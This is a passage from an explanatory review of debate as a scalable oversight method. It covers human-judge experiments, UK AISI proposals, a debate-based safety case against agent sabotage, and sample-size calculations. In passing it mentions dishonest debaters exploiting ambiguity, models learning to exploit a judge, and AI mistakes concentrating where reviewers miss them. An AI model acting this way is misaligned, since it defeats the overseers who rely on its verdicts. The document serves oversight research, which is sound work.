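The 51.7% figure also relies on extending the lines well beyond the data and assuming that they would not flatten out for stronger models. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, and the researchers used 20 questions from each set.

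Even within the tested range, a rising rating doesn't show that debate helps a judge find the truth. One of the sets was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has no hidden passage. A stronger judge is more likely to know the answers already, so its rating could rise even if it ignored the debate. The Arena ratings have a similar problem, because people may prefer a reply for its style. Models trained to win can learn to exploit a particular judge, but the debaters' flat ratings came from models that researchers had only told to debate.

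### A task where judges are close to guessing

All these experiments used questions with a known answer, but even experts have trouble judging which research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge this without a debate, by having them predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

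The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The lowest score was about 41%, and every model except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing. Several of the models were newer than the one that wrote the proposals, so weak general ability doesn't explain their poor scores. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at long practical tasks, scored close to chance. A capability gap based on general rankings would have been a poor predictor of how well they could judge research.

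The models also made mistakes that a debater could exploit. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The researchers were not reliable judges at first either. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about but only 49% of the time overall, so discussion didn't necessarily improve their judgement in general. It may mainly have helped them recognise which of their opinions were well founded.

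Readers commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. One estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. Another asked whether the models would do better if they debated the proposals first.

That would be a good test of whether debate changes the models' choices, but a poor test of whether it improves them, because the only answer key is the opinion of researchers who had read each proposal briefly. If a model disagreed with them after a debate, the debate might have misled the model or revealed a flaw the researchers had missed.

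## Which human experiments are proposed now, and how large must they be?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants researchers to run more debates with people. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, proposes using human participants wherever language models can't yet carry out a protocol. The agenda lists questions about protocols and judges, but researchers have to design the experiments themselves.

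### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the institute outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In their example, an AI company lets an agent do research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

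The agent can make some mistakes, but they must be too rare to add up to sabotage within one run. Suppose a run involves 2,000 actions and sabotage takes at least ten bad ones. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, about one run in 20,000 will contain at least ten bad actions. If the chance is 1%, more than 99% of runs will. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rough estimate of the error rate isn't enough.

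Debate keeps the error rate down only if its verdicts are reliable. In the sketch, the verdicts come from a model that imitates human judges, so the developer has to show that people make few systematic errors on the questions they judge in debates, and that the model imitates people accurately. Random errors matter less because they should average out during training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence about human error. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers. Elsewhere, they could check only that verdicts look reasonable and that judges don't fall for known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that good judging in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that nobody knows how low systematic error must be. They offer no evidence for stability, the assumption that small changes in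 the inputs don't change the answer. In a post based on their sketch, UK AISI adds that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple debates that broke arguments down very little.

### Trying out the protocols

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from shifting the meaning of their words. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later debate. Michael and colleagues' debates didn't use it, and UK AISI asks whether a human experiment can replicate its benefit. The original work was informal, so a replication would also be the first proper measurement of that benefit.

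Researchers could use the teams of two that Barnes and colleagues suggested, with one partner out of the room. Opponents could question the absent partner in half of the debates but not in the other half, with the same people and preparation time in both. The dishonest teams would need coaching in ambiguous arguments, because otherwise there might be no problem for cross-examination to fix. If coached liars won just as often when opponents could question their partners, that would count against cross-examination.

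Researchers should also record how often honest partners contradict each other. If they often do, the experiment may have failed because two people are a poor substitute for two copies of a model. AI debaters with human judges would avoid this problem, and current models argue well enough for the role. However, models trained to be truthful may not exploit ambiguity very well.

The institute also proposes running prover-estimator debate with people. One player, Alice, would break a claim into parts, and the other, Bob, would say how likely each part is to be true. Researchers could vary whether Alice's claim is true and whether her argument depends on every part being right. In some of the false arguments, they could plant a flaw whose location neither player knows. The researchers would measure how often the final answer is right and how much Alice earns.

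The protocol would have failed at the task it was designed for if Alice regularly gained from planted flaws. It might be safe but not much use if experts who knew the right answer could rarely find an argument stable enough to win. The arguments would have to be small, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of true and false parts, and there are eight combinations for three parts and 1,024 for ten. The players would also need a lot of practice, because the theorem is about a Bob who has adapted to Alice's strategy, and a beginner's losses would be weak evidence about it.

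The third proposal is to test stability directly, and UK AISI knows of no earlier work on this. Researchers could reword a question, change the order of the parts or replace one judge with another, and count how often the final answer changes. They would also need to repeat some debates unchanged, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If 8% of answers change on an exact repeat, then 9% changing after rewording would mean the wording hardly matters, while 30% would mean the protocol is probably too sensitive for questions like these.

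Researchers can do some of this testing without new participants, by shifting each probability people have already given by a percentage point or two and recalculating the result. If shifts smaller than the ordinary disagreement between people often reverse the answer, the safety case can't assume that answers to that kind of question are stable.

### Getting better verdicts

The institute's other proposals are about judges. They would apply to other ways of collecting human feedback too, but each has an obvious version for debate.

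| Proposal | What researchers would vary | What they would measure | What would count against debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight verdicts by confidence | Equal or weighted votes | Accuracy of the combined verdict | Skilled liars make judges confident as well as wrong |
| Pool several judges | Number of judges per debate | Accuracy as the panel grows | Accuracy levels off too low because judges share mistakes |
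| Let judges discuss | Discussion or separate votes | How often right and wrong judges change their minds | Right judges give way more often than wrong ones |
| Allow time to reflect | Time per debate | Accuracy, and correct verdicts per hour | More time doesn't help on hard questions |

Researchers could weight verdicts by confidence, either by counting a judge's less confident verdicts for less or by giving less weight to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues' most confident judges were right more often, but relying on them alone would have meant discarding 72% of the verdicts. The reported percentages imply that, across only 72 groups, confidence-weighted votes produced just two more correct group verdicts than equal votes, so a larger experiment could easily reverse the order.

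Pooling judges' votes helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If m judges' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark for juries made up of a single Qwen3 model. With a correlation of 0.95, 11 jurors provide about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Errors were still correlated in juries that mixed models from different developers. Researchers would need to estimate this correlation for human judges before deciding how many to hire.

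Discussion didn't help the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who talked in groups of two to four for 3–10 minutes. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, telling each judge to start from a true or a false view of the topic. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. The mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. These results suggest that a larger study with people could compare panels whose members share an opinion or a profession with panels whose members don't.

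UK AISI suggests that judges should ideally decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions and spend longer on those in between. An experiment could test whether people do this and how they use the time. In Liu and colleagues' detective study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may just have been more careful readers, which researchers could test by giving a randomly chosen half of the judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence.

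### Working around the questions people get wrong

Even a good panel may have blind spots nobody knows about. Irving's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a protocol that could tolerate some of them. Suppose people are wrong about at most 5% of the relevant questions, but we don't know which. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overrule the human answer on up to 5% of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that survives whichever answers he overrules.

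Suppose Alice says that most of 60 studies support a drug, and people agree that 40 do. Bob can overrule three of these judgements, but that leaves 37, so Alice still wins. If only 32 studies supported the drug, Bob could reduce the count to 29 and win even if people had judged every study correctly, so the protocol rejects some true answers in order to block false ones.

To keep Bob from rejecting more than 5% of questions, Irving suggests saving a copy of him at the start and asking it whether it would reject each question. Researchers could check that the copy stays within the limit by testing it on a random sample. However, the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance.

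It is harder to decide which questions the 5% refers to. If it means 5% of a million studies that people might have to judge, Bob can reject 50,000 of them, including all 60 in this debate. A commenter made a similar objection using computer programs instead of studies. The limit could also give false reassurance, because people might be wrong about only 5% of ordinary questions while skilled debaters steer most debates towards that 5%. To estimate human error for this protocol, researchers would therefore need questions from debates between trained debaters rather than ordinary exam questions.

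Another commenter asked how to measure the error rate without an answer key. One reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. It also suggested raising the limit until the AI system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. The second method would show how much protection is possible while the system still makes useful progress, but not whether that protection is enough.

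### How many judgements does a comparison take?

Suppose researchers want to know whether debate keeps its advantage over consultancy as questions get harder. They randomly assign each judge to one debate or one consultancy, and each judge gives one verdict. On easy questions, they expect judges to be right 85% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy, which is close to what Michael and colleagues found.

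The number of judgements they need in each condition is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 247.

If there is no real difference, the 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The middle bracket measures how much individual verdicts vary, and the 0.10 is the difference the researchers hope to detect. They therefore need about 250 judgements per condition, or 500 in total. If debate's advantage were only five points (85% against 80%), they would need about 900 per condition.

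An experiment on easy questions can show only that debate helps on easy questions. To detect a ten-point change in debate's advantage over consultancy on hard questions, researchers need to test both methods on both easy and hard questions, which makes four groups. Because this means comparing two differences, each with its own random error, it takes about 500 judgements per group, or 2,000 in total, if verdicts vary about as much on hard questions as on easy ones. Verdicts on hard questions may vary more, because variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. If debate and consultancy both gave 70% accuracy on hard questions, each group would need about 580 judgements.

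If debate's advantage over consultancy fell from ten points to zero, that would be strong evidence against relying on debate for harder tasks. But even with 2,000 judgements, the margin of error on the estimated change would be about seven points either way. Researchers would also need to avoid questions that are too easy. If consultancy already gives 97% accuracy on the easy set, debate can't add ten points, and a larger gain on the hard set might mean only that there was more room to improve.

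Existing studies are much smaller. Carro and colleagues' comparison had fewer than 100 judgements per condition, which gave it 80% power only for a difference of about 21 points. They had planned for a much larger effect, so they calculated that the whole experiment needed at least 200 people, or 20 in each of ten groups. In a design with four groups, an effect of the size they assumed would be a change of 40 to 50 points in debate's advantage.

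Small studies can also find effects that disappear with more participants. Recchia and colleagues tested whether research tips from an AI system help people check its answers. Among the first 67 participants, those given the tips did slightly but significantly worse. There was no significant difference among the next 39 participants or overall. If the researchers had stopped after the first group, they would have reported that the tips made people worse at checking answers.

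### Why repeated judges and questions raise the numbers

The formula assumes every verdict is independent, but experimenters usually ask each judge several questions and show each question to several judges. If one judge is unusually gullible, ten verdicts from that judge provide less information than ten verdicts from different people. With ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between a judge's verdicts, researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many verdicts, or about 360 per condition instead of 250. They can avoid much of this increase by having every judge take part in both conditions, so that a gullible judge affects both.

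In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the probability people gave to the right answer varied much more between questions than between people. If a typical person gives the right answer to a typical question a probability of 75%, the study's estimates imply that a person one standard deviation worse would give it 69%. On a question one standard deviation harder, the typical person would give the right answer a probability of 56%.

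Using the same questions for debate and consultancy removes most of this variation from the comparison. But debate may help more with some questions than with others of similar difficulty. If its benefit varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers who used only 20 easy and 20 hard questions could not get an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point change with any number of judges, because the result would depend too much on which questions they chose. With 100 of each, they would need about 760 judgements per group. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges but only four stories, so more judges alone wouldn't have shown whether rhetoric has the same effect in other stories.

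Recchia and colleagues also recommend a tougher comparison, open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it has chosen. They know of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which a protocol beat open consultancy. Adding this condition at both levels of difficulty would raise the total from 2,000 to about 3,000 independent judgements.

The safety case may need even more questions, because it has to show that errors are rare. If judges answer 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, researchers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 questions without a mistake. By comparison, Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong 12% of the time. Researchers would also need several judges per question to separate systematic errors from random ones. With ten judges per question,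 even 300 questions would require 3,000 verdicts.

### Do human judges still matter if AI does the judging?

These experiments are expensive, and human judges may play only a small part in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that human ratings are expensive and that developers often collect them separately from training. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, an AI judge gave every verdict. People can still guide an AI judge through a "constitution", a set of written rules, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes. If people only write the rules and audit the results, an experiment on human verdicts may do little to help developers predict what their models will learn.

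Results from human judges may not transfer to AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate made people more accurate but didn't help most of the AI judges. A developer who plans to use an AI judge has good reason to test that judge instead of people, and doing so is also much cheaper.

By contrast, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement matters at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. The debate safety case depends on human judgement even though a model gives the verdicts, because the model is supposed to imitate people. A model that does this perfectly will repeat any mistake that most people share.

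Auditing is also a form of judging, and may be harder than judging a typical debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Auditors may also expect a generally reliable system to be right, as some of Recchia and colleagues' participants did.

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so there is a strong case for moving people from routine judging to auditing. This makes it more important to know how well they audit. Suppose auditors find mistakes in 1% of a large random sample of AI verdicts. That same result would mean a true error rate of 1.25% if they notice 80% of mistakes, but 10% if they notice only 10%. Developers could estimate how many mistakes auditors notice by slipping debates with known wrong verdicts into the sample, as long as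 those mistakes are as hard to spot as the ones training produces.
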